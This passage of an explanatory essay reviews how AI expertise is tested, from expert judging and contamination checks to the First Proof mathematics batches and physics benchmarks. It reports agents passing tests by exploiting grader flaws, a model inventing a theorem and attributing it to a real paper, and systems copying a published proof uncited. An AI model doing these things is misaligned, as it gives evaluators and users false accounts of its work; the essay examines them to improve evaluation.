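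In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues had specialists mark a model's answers directly, without a hidden human for comparison. The two physicists on the team asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 eleven questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. The team then made two altered versions, one for each topic, by uploading ten papers from an online archive of fringe physics and telling the model to treat them as authoritative. These versions scored between 0 and 2. Their answers included the claim that the fine-structure constant follows from the best way of packing spheres.

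The altered versions wrote as fluently as the original, and the authors who were not physicists could not have told the difference without the physicists' help. This shows the need for expert judges more clearly than a test with a hidden human could, because the answers still sounded professional after becoming far less accurate. The unaltered model's good marks are less impressive, because any system trained on the internet should be able to answer some of the questions, such as "Do gravitational waves exist?" and "Has LIGO detected gravitational waves?" (LIGO is the American observatory that first detected them).

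Specialists also have to know which claims to ignore. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research whose colleagues had stopped believing his results, published a paper claiming new evidence for the waves. Collins asked other researchers in the field and found that he was the only person who had read it. Yet in 2015 the paper passed the automatic screening of a physics preprint server. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne attribute decisions to ignore a paper largely to unwritten knowledge that scientists pick up in conversation. A judge could test whether a system has this knowledge by showing it a respectable-looking paper that specialists disregard.

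### Follow-up questions and fresh problems

An expert who questions a system directly can follow up on its answers, as the examiner does in Turing's example, perhaps by changing one condition in a definition and asking what follows. Universities examine doctoral candidates this way. According to *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025), an oral examination helps examiners judge whether a thesis is original and whether its author understands the subject. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) argues that a student who can reason through follow-up questions and defend a decision has shown understanding in a way that written work cannot fake.

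These arguments come from experience with students, who can prepare for only a limited number of questions. A language model is trained on far more text than any student has read, so an examiner may have to probe further to find something that was not in its training data.

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) automates this kind of questioning. After a correct answer, the software asks a more specialised question, and before each question it looks up a fact to check the reply against. For example, if a model correctly answers a question about influenza and mentions the virus, the software might ask which mutations make the virus resistant to the drug oseltamivir. Five commercial models answered questions on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. They were right 92–100% of the time on common knowledge, 52–84% at textbook level and 17–77% at professional level.

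The fall is large, but it doesn't show that following up exposed the gaps, because the questions also became harder by design. The models might have done just as badly if Sheppert had asked the hardest ones first. All the questions asked for facts, in forms such as "What is" or "Name the", so a model that knew more facts would get further without reasoning any better. An examiner would also ask why the mutation has its effect, or what would happen if the drug worked differently.

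A medical test reverses the roles by having the candidate ask the questions. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes 1,152 simulated cases, prepared by physicians, in which a model has to ask about symptoms and choose examinations and tests before making a diagnosis. The models could diagnose conditions from well-described cases, but did significantly worse when they had to find the information themselves. This supports interactive testing, because finding the relevant facts is part of a physician's work, and a written question that supplies them all doesn't test that skill.

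Oral examinations take a lot of examiners' time, and nobody can check the verdict afterwards without a full transcript. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a review of medical and paramedical education, found that examinations with set cases and marking criteria were consistently more reliable than traditional ones, but still needed about six to ten cases or examiners for good reliability. Correlations between oral marks and marks in written or practical examinations ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. The review takes this as a sign that oral examinations test different skills, such as clinical reasoning and communication, but inconsistent marking would also lower the correlations.

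By that standard, most oral tests of language models are too small. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* (2026), Huang, Choudhary and colleagues gave six leading models three cases in the style of the oral exam for American surgeons. Three senior surgeons marked the answers without knowing whose they were. All six models passed or came close. Three cases can show that the models handle some surgical problems well, but three cases cover very little of what a surgeon has to know.

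None of these studies compared specialists who could ask follow-up questions with specialists who only read the answers. Rathi and colleagues made the same comparison with ordinary judges and found only a small, statistically insignificant advantage for those who asked the questions. Specialists might gain more because they know which follow-up questions are difficult, but the evidence for this is indirect.

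Better evidence shows that specialists can devise revealing problems. Collins and colleagues told a panel of language models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a system, because the frequency of its waves would be too low.

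The request may have been unfair, because it presented the discovery as a fact and asked for an article. A model might have spotted the errors if asked whether the discovery was possible. Collins and colleagues also didn't give the same request to physicists for comparison. Still, the models' mistakes are informative, because the relevant facts about neutron stars and LIGO are well known and the models only had to apply them to a case that nobody would normally write about. Collins, who is not a physicist, thought of the problem. He knew enough about the field to invent a case that looked plausible but was impossible, and this exposed the models' errors without follow-up questions.

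## Familiar problems rewritten or altered

Collins could invent his impossible black hole because he had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. Examiners who need hundreds of questions usually start from an existing test and alter its problems or commission similar new ones. If a system does worse on the new problems than on the old ones, it may have relied on stored answers. Most of these experiments use mathematics because the problems are easy to alter and the answers are easy to check.

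### How contamination happens

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is copying. Researchers publish benchmarks online for others to use, and people repeat the questions in papers, forums and teaching material. Developers who gather web text in bulk collect these copies too. They may also collect paraphrases and translations, which can teach a model the answer without sharing any wording with the test.

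A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on many similar questions, even if none of them is in the test. This is contamination only in a loose sense, but like coaching, it can raise the model's score more than its ability. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suggest that developers may also raise scores less directly, by saving several versions of a model during training and releasing the one that scores best on a benchmark.

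Finally, a system with web access may find posted answers during the test, even if the questions are newer than its training data.

### Checks and what they miss

Developers often search their training text for runs of words that also occur in a test, and remove the matches. This catches copies but misses translations and most paraphrases. Some developers also compare numerical representations of meaning, which can catch paraphrases, but they must decide how similar is too similar. Outsiders can rarely run either check because most companies keep their training data private. Finding a match also doesn't prove that it helped the model. The developers of Llemma, a family of mathematical models, found a few problems from a popular school-mathematics benchmark in their training text, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the models did about as well on new problems as on the benchmark.

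Another check compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. It doesn't require access to the training data, and a sudden drop at the cutoff date suggests contamination. But scores may also drop because the later problems are harder, since competitions vary in difficulty from year to year. The check can also miss contamination if the later problems closely resemble earlier ones, or if the developer added newer text in a final round of training.

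An examiner can also give a model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the second half word for word, much as Prashanth and colleagues did with passages of training text. If the wording is long and unpredictable, an exact match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question. A model that fails the test may still have retained the answer without the exact words, or learned it from a translation, so failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the question.

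Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the benchmark's text. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on new problems, but there were exceptions. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest and highest probabilities in the study, yet lost similar amounts of accuracy. Math-Shepherd lost more than almost any other model, although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that scored reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about the solutions. Evidence that a test was in a model's training data is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the model's score depends on that data.

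### A fresh set matched to an old benchmark

GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 school-mathematics word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write a new set, GSM1k, without help from language models. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what selling price per share would earn him $24. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for problems that took a given number of steps to solve. Reviewers then discarded problems with disputed answers, and the researchers dropped others until the answers in the two sets were of similar size. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

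The study carefully checked whether the old and new sets were equally difficult. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. The developers of the leading models may have removed the test from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have removed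 the test from the training data for only its largest model.

A model whose score drops may still do more than recall answers. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The score on new problems is a better measure of ability than the gap, which mainly shows how far to distrust the old score.

GSM1k could serve this purpose only while it was secret. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025, and once a test set is public, its questions can end up in models' training data.

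### How much a gap can show

Suppose a model solves 90% of 200 old problems and 80% of 200 fresh ones. The gap is 10 points, but both scores are estimates from a limited number of problems. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 3 to 17 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be small or very large. With sets as large as GSM1k and GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the margin would shrink from 7 points to less than 3.

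Even a gap that is not due to chance may not be caused by memorisation. A model that has seen none of the problems might solve 95% of easy ones and 70% of hard ones. If the fresh set contains a larger share of hard problems, the same gap appears.

| | Old set | Fresh set |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 160, of which 152 solved | 80, of which 76 solved |
| Hard problems | 40, of which 28 solved | 120, of which 84 solved |
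| Score | 90% | 80% |

An examiner can check whether the fresh set is harder by giving both sets to people who have seen neither. If they score 85% on the old set and 75% on the fresh one, the difference in difficulty is enough to explain the model's 10-point gap. If they score 85% and 84%, it explains about 1 point and leaves 9. However, the human scores are estimates too. If they also rest on 200 answers per set, and all answers are independent, the interval for the remaining gap runs from about −1 to 19 points. Because it now includes zero, a small human comparison may not show whether difficulty explains the whole gap.

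Older models can serve the same purpose if their training ended before the old test came out. Zhang and colleagues tried two, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and found almost no difference between the sets. This is weaker support than the human results, because models that old solve very few problems of this kind, so their accuracy has little room to fall.

### Changed names and numbers

Commissioning new problems is slow and expensive. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. The steps of the solution stayed the same, so a model that had learned the method should have done equally well. They also made a version in which each problem contained an irrelevant statement. Some of the results, in percent, were:

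| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data.

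The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for significance as if each model's score on the 100 original problems were exact. They concede that their results are not significant if the scores on the original and new problems are both treated as estimates. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues for applying basic statistics to such comparisons. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

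Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the point about larger numbers and reported that models such as Gemma 2 9B added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But the researchers tested the arithmetic by itself, and a model may make more mistakes when it also has to keep track of a story.

Still, 21 of the 25 original models scored higher on the old problems than they typically did on the new ones. If the changes made no difference, we would expect a more even split. But all the models faced the same problems, so larger numbers in the new ones could have lowered all their scores. Some of the models probably depended on familiar wording or numbers, but the experiment can't support a conclusion about language models in general.

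The irrelevant statements had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 repeat of this test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the original problems with irrelevant statements were never public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements, and accuracy again fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the 945 statements as truly irrelevant. For example, it kept a statement that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one that an item had been on sale at another price the month before. On the 117 remaining problems,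 accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points for all three models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because it was also in the original test. If removing the ambiguous statements eliminates its drop in score, then much of the 2024 result is due to the wording of the problems and not just to the progress of newer models. The wording could mislead people too, since a pupil might assume that a teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason.

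One weakness of this explanation is that a language model decided which statements were ambiguous. GPT-5.5 may have rejected exactly those statements that mislead language models, including some that would not mislead a careful person. A second model checked the same statements and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero on that selection too. Some of the answers originally counted as errors were also plainly wrong. In one problem, an eraser now costs $6.75 and prices were 10% lower last year. When asked what the shopper should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off the current price.

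### Changes that break the usual method

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem can't expose a model that applies a memorized method without checking whether it fits. An examiner has to change the problem so that the method fails. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark based on American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem, changing as little of the text as they could. The original problem's method still solved the simple variant but not the hard one.

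In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are now 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the other two must be that person's neighbours, in either order, so 20 orders qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

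| Model | Original (%) | Simple variant (%) | Hard variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard variants. This proves little by itself, since the variants were harder by design and no people took the test for comparison. The errors are more revealing, because difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why a model would give the old answer to the new problem. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. The figures are rough because the samples were small, and in other cases it may be hard to tell a memorised method from an ordinary misreading.

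MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, showed the clearest sign of memorisation in the study. MATH has one part for training models and another for testing them. MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 5% of those from the test part. On simple variants of the training problems, it solved 7%. These variants need the same method as the originals, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The stronger models did about equally well on both parts.

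### Changed rules

An examiner can also keep the task and change the rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including adding in unusual number bases, writing programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judging chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

In base 9, digits go up to 8 and a column carries at nine. To add 35 and 46, start with 5 and 6, which make eleven, or one nine and two left over. The last digit is therefore 2, and the carried 1 plus 3 and 4 makes 8. The answer is 82, whereas in base 10 it is 81. Someone who understands carrying can adapt to the new base, but relying on memorized base 10 sums gives the wrong answer.

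A model might fail only because it did not understand the instructions, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question about each new rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse under the new rules. Some models added almost perfectly in base 10 but got almost no answers right in another base.

Wu and colleagues admit that the new rules may make a task harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are sometimes longer. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Base 8 should be no easier than base 9 for someone working out the sum, so the difference probably reflects how often each base appeared in the models' training data. Comparing two altered versions avoids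 much of the problem of matching an altered test's difficulty to the original's.

The models relied on more than memory. On most tasks they did better than chance under the new rules, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the new ones. On addition problems, giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in accuracy between the usual and new rules but did not close it. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can both reason and recite.

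### Consistency on easy questions

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. The best evidence about variants for current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times without web search or other tools.

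The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times in a row. The five models averaged 86% by this standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98% on a single try and 92% on whole families.

Scores inevitably fall when one mistake in 16 answers counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have got only about 70% of families right. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, most of which it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

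Inconsistency of this kind is not good evidence of memorisation. A model that had memorised the originals should do better on them than on the variants, but the best 12 models did about equally well on both. Kelly and colleagues also wrote new questions, so the models should have had no stored answers to them. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Only 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a key condition changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same mistake about the round table, so the newest models still make it, though it accounts for a small share of their errors.

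Consistency also doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model with a stored answer can repeat it perfectly. It still matters, because expertise has to be reliable. A system that can solve a problem but sometimes fails on an equivalent one has the ability in some sense, but a user can't depend on it.

The choice of questions makes the models look worse than they would on everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three out of four people had solved the original, which makes people look better. Even so, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models. Nobody asked them to answer the variants or to answer the same question twice, so it is unclear whether they would be more consistent than the models.

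On text, the best models now come close to the consistency that models lacked in the earlier experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra got 98.3% of whole families right in mathematics and rule-following, a category that includes manipulating symbols by arbitrary rules. Such results depend on how long a model reasons. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% in this category at its high reasoning setting and 55.1% at its low one, so an examiner who tests a model only at a low setting may underestimate its ability. With pictures, the same change of setting raised Gemini's score only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

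### Passes obtained by cheating

A system can also pass a test of entirely new problems without solving them, if a flaw in the test lets it satisfy the grader. This is most likely when the system works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, and a program checks the result.

A flaw in a test can greatly reduce its likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, 70% of systems with the ability and 5% of those without it passed test B, a ratio of 14. Suppose half of the systems that would otherwise fail can pass by exploiting a flaw. Then 85% of systems with the ability and 52.5% of those without it pass. The ratio drops to 1.6, which makes this difficult, secret test about as uninformative as the easy public one.

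The score alone does not show whether a system cheated, but a record of what it did may. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to search these records for cheating with software and to share what they find, so that others can repair their tests. A false pass does not prove that the system lacks the ability, because a system may cheat on a task it could have done honestly. The examiner has to repeat the run after the flaw is fixed.

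## Problems with no published solution

A rewritten problem still has a published original, and a system that has studied the original closely may already have most of what it needs. Examiners can avoid this by setting problems with no published solution. Mathematicians are a good source, because they often prove small results on the way to larger ones and keep the proofs private until the larger paper is ready. A system cannot have stored such a proof unless someone leaked it, but it may have stored a proof of something similar. The examiner also knows that the problem has a solution and roughly how long people took to find it.

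First Proof, a project by a group of research mathematicians, tested AI systems in 2026 on three batches of ten problems with no published solution. The organisers tightened the procedure after the first batch, so the later scores are much more informative than the earlier ones.

### The first batch

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, which they posted in encrypted form and revealed about a week later. Until then, anyone could try the questions by any method, but nobody formally graded the attempts.

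OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and asked the model to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. It had also believed in its proof for problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary.

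Five correct proofs of unpublished results would be impressive, but it is unclear how many the model would have found without human help. A person who picks out the correct proof from several, or decides which failed strategy to retry, is doing part of the expert's work. OpenAI conceded that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation.

### A controlled test

The organisers of First Proof's second batch asked for problems with proofs of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except through a service that kept no record. They used it to give the problems to several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. The organisers dropped two other candidates, one because a model reduced it to a published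 result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. A specialist also checked each human solution.

The organisers then ran every system themselves on rented computers. Each system received the ten problems, had 24 hours and no human help, and returned one solution per problem. It could download papers from the internet. The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. (A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools, repeated attempts and checks.)

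Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard to referee the solutions. They knew the systems only by random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three of them rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection, and an editorial board made the final decision. Either of the first two ratings counted as a pass. A solution with a mathematical error could still pass if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error and that no one would need to check the correction. Referees could not fail a correct proof for bad writing or missing citations.

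Some of the failures show why the referees had to be specialists. Problem 4, by Larry Guth, concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, and easily deduced the answer from it. On Problem 5, the model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", and the whole proof depended on the difference. The referees often found that solutions set out the routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one. A grader who checked only the steps on the page could easily have passed such a proof.

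### Scores in the second and third batches

The best system in the second batch was ProofCouncil, a harness based mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. According to the editorial verdicts, it passed six of the ten problems, though Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best score as "six or seven". ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. The organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did so alone and ProofCouncil had done at least as well on every other problem. A score of seven is therefore partly an estimate. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA passed five each, and a harness from Princeton, which had technical faults, passed one. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems.

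The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees again judged anonymous solutions, but now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof also introduced negative marks, so a wrong proof scored lower than no proof. The table combines First Proof's results with those in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

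| System | Main models | Problems solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Anthropic's Siege attempted five of the problems and solved three, declining to answer the rest. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All of its solutions contained major errors, and the referees considered it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. But Humanize was the only open-weight entrant, and its harness may have been partly to blame. Harnesses clearly differ in quality, since MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

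ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run on the ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra cost $36. The score of 7 is more relevant to a user who wants to know what the model can do in a single attempt, and the score of 9 to one who can afford about $190 per problem.

### How much ten problems can show

Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. The simple method from the previous section, which adds and subtracts two standard errors, even gives an impossible upper limit of 109% for a score of 9 out of 10. A better method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true success rate that is compatible with the observed score. If a system's true rate were 40%, for example, the standard error on ten problems would be

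√(0.4 × 0.6/10) ≈ 0.155.

If a system's true success rate were 40%, a score of 7 out of 10 would be 1.94 standard errors too high, just inside the usual limit of 1.96. The 95% interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 40% to 89%, and for 9 out of 10 it runs from about 60% to 98%.

The two intervals overlap widely, so ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance. The systems faced the same problems, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but ProofCouncil can have solved at most three that GPT-6 Astra missed. The open-weight system's result is much clearer, because the interval for 0 out of 10 runs from 0% to about 28% and doesn't overlap with either of the others.

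These calculations treat the ten problems as a random sample of similar ones, but the organisers chose them for variety and, for at least the second batch, screened them first. Comparing batches is even harder. OpenAI's entrant went from five problems to seven, but the second batch had different problems and allowed longer proofs.

Human estimates of difficulty do not help much in matching one batch of problems to another. Problem 6 in the second batch took its two authors four to five months of serious effort, yet two systems solved it almost flawlessly. Problem 8's authors expected an advanced graduate student in the field to be able to solve it, but all four systems failed.

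### Unpublished problems close to published work

An unpublished problem can still closely resemble a published one. Problem 2 of First Proof's second batch was about Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. Richard Schwartz published a proof in 2025 that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For Problem 2, he replaced the smoothly bent paper with a surface made of triangles that stretch and shrink in certain ways, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit.

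Schwartz's theorem did not apply to this surface. In a statement registered before the test, he wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to translate it fairly quickly. Someone who didn't know it might work on the problem for years, as he had.

Three systems solved Problem 2, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places and used its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited older papers on Möbius bands but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it, but only as background for another part of the proof. The organisers noted that a journal would have treated such a submission from a person as plagiarism.

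These solutions are closer to adapting a nearby solution, one of the intermediate degrees of memorisation in the polygon example, than to verbatim recall, since the original proof would not have answered the question. Finding the right paper and adapting its argument to a new setting is a large part of a mathematician's work, and the systems did it well. But their success is not evidence that they could have found Schwartz's central idea themselves. The systems could also have downloaded the paper during the test, so the copied labels don't show that they had memorised it.

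Problem 5 gives much better evidence of originality. It asked whether heat spreading along a rod, with random noise everywhere and a sudden push wherever the temperature is zero, can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Three mathematicians had spent four to five weeks proving that it cannot, and one of them wrote beforehand that the push was too irregular for the classical methods. ProofCouncil did use a classical argument, after first proving an estimate that controlled the push. Its proof differed from the human one and established a stronger result along the way. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

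ProofCouncil combined existing tools in a way that was new to specialists who knew the literature. One of those tools, stochastic sewing, also appears in the human proof, but ProofCouncil could not have produced its proof by repeating a stored copy of the human solution.

A new problem can also be easy. Problem 7 concerned a geometric object that its authors had only recently defined and that seems to have had no exact precedent. They needed about four hours to find the answer, and all four systems found it too. An examiner therefore needs to know how close the nearest published result is and how long people took to solve the problem, both of which are recorded in First Proof's registered statements.

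### Physics calculations

Refereeing proofs takes many specialists, so some examiners choose problems whose answers a program can check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. Each answer is a number, or a short list of numbers, that is hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve a problem in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring specialties would take much longer.

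Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer helped. One paper studied how information escapes from a black hole in a universe with five dimensions, and the new problem required a similar result in four. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same kind of mistake when it gave the old answer to the altered round-table problem.

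OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The 95% interval for this score runs from about 90% to nearly 100%. It failed only on a problem that no system solved, which required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

Without web access, both models solved 46. Some of the problems rely on notation or formulas that a person would have to look up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Such memorisation is compatible with expertise, because the systems still had to choose the right formulas, adapt them and calculate correctly, as the human experts did.

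The result does not show that GPT-6 Astra can do a physicist's job, because all the problems extend known results with known techniques, and someone had already decided what to calculate. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a related problem when the first one proves too hard. Two smaller weaknesses of the test are that each system ran only once on each version and that solutions might have leaked, since some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

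### Wrong answers in the answer key

GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several more of the physics problems. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of GPT-6 Astra's disputed answers turned out to be right.

Such corrections to the answer key can bias a score upwards, because examiners usually recheck only the answers that disagree with it. If a system and the key share a mistake, nobody notices. Shared mistakes should be rare with long numerical answers, although an expert and a model could still make the same error in reasoning.

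Errors in the answer key are a bigger problem when test makers select questions that are hard for AI. Humanity's Last Exam, a large benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers many academic fields, and its makers rejected submitted questions that leading models could answer. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers.

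Keeping only the questions a model appears to get wrong can greatly increase the share with errors in the answer key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and the makers keep only those where a model's answer differs from the key. If the model is right 80% of the time, it will match the key on 760 of the 950 sound questions, so 190 sound questions remain. It will match almost none of the 50 wrong answers, so nearly all of those questions remain too. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

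A perfect expert would score only about 79% on such a test. A much higher score would be suspicious, because the easiest way to reproduce the key's wrong answers is to have seen the key. The numbers are invented, but they show why examiners should check the answers most carefully after filtering the questions.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on it and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts regraded models' work, found broken evaluations among physics benchmarks too.

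First Proof is less vulnerable because its referees judge each proof on its merits rather than comparing it with a stored answer. A system can therefore pass with a proof its examiners had not thought of.

### Who has seen the private problems

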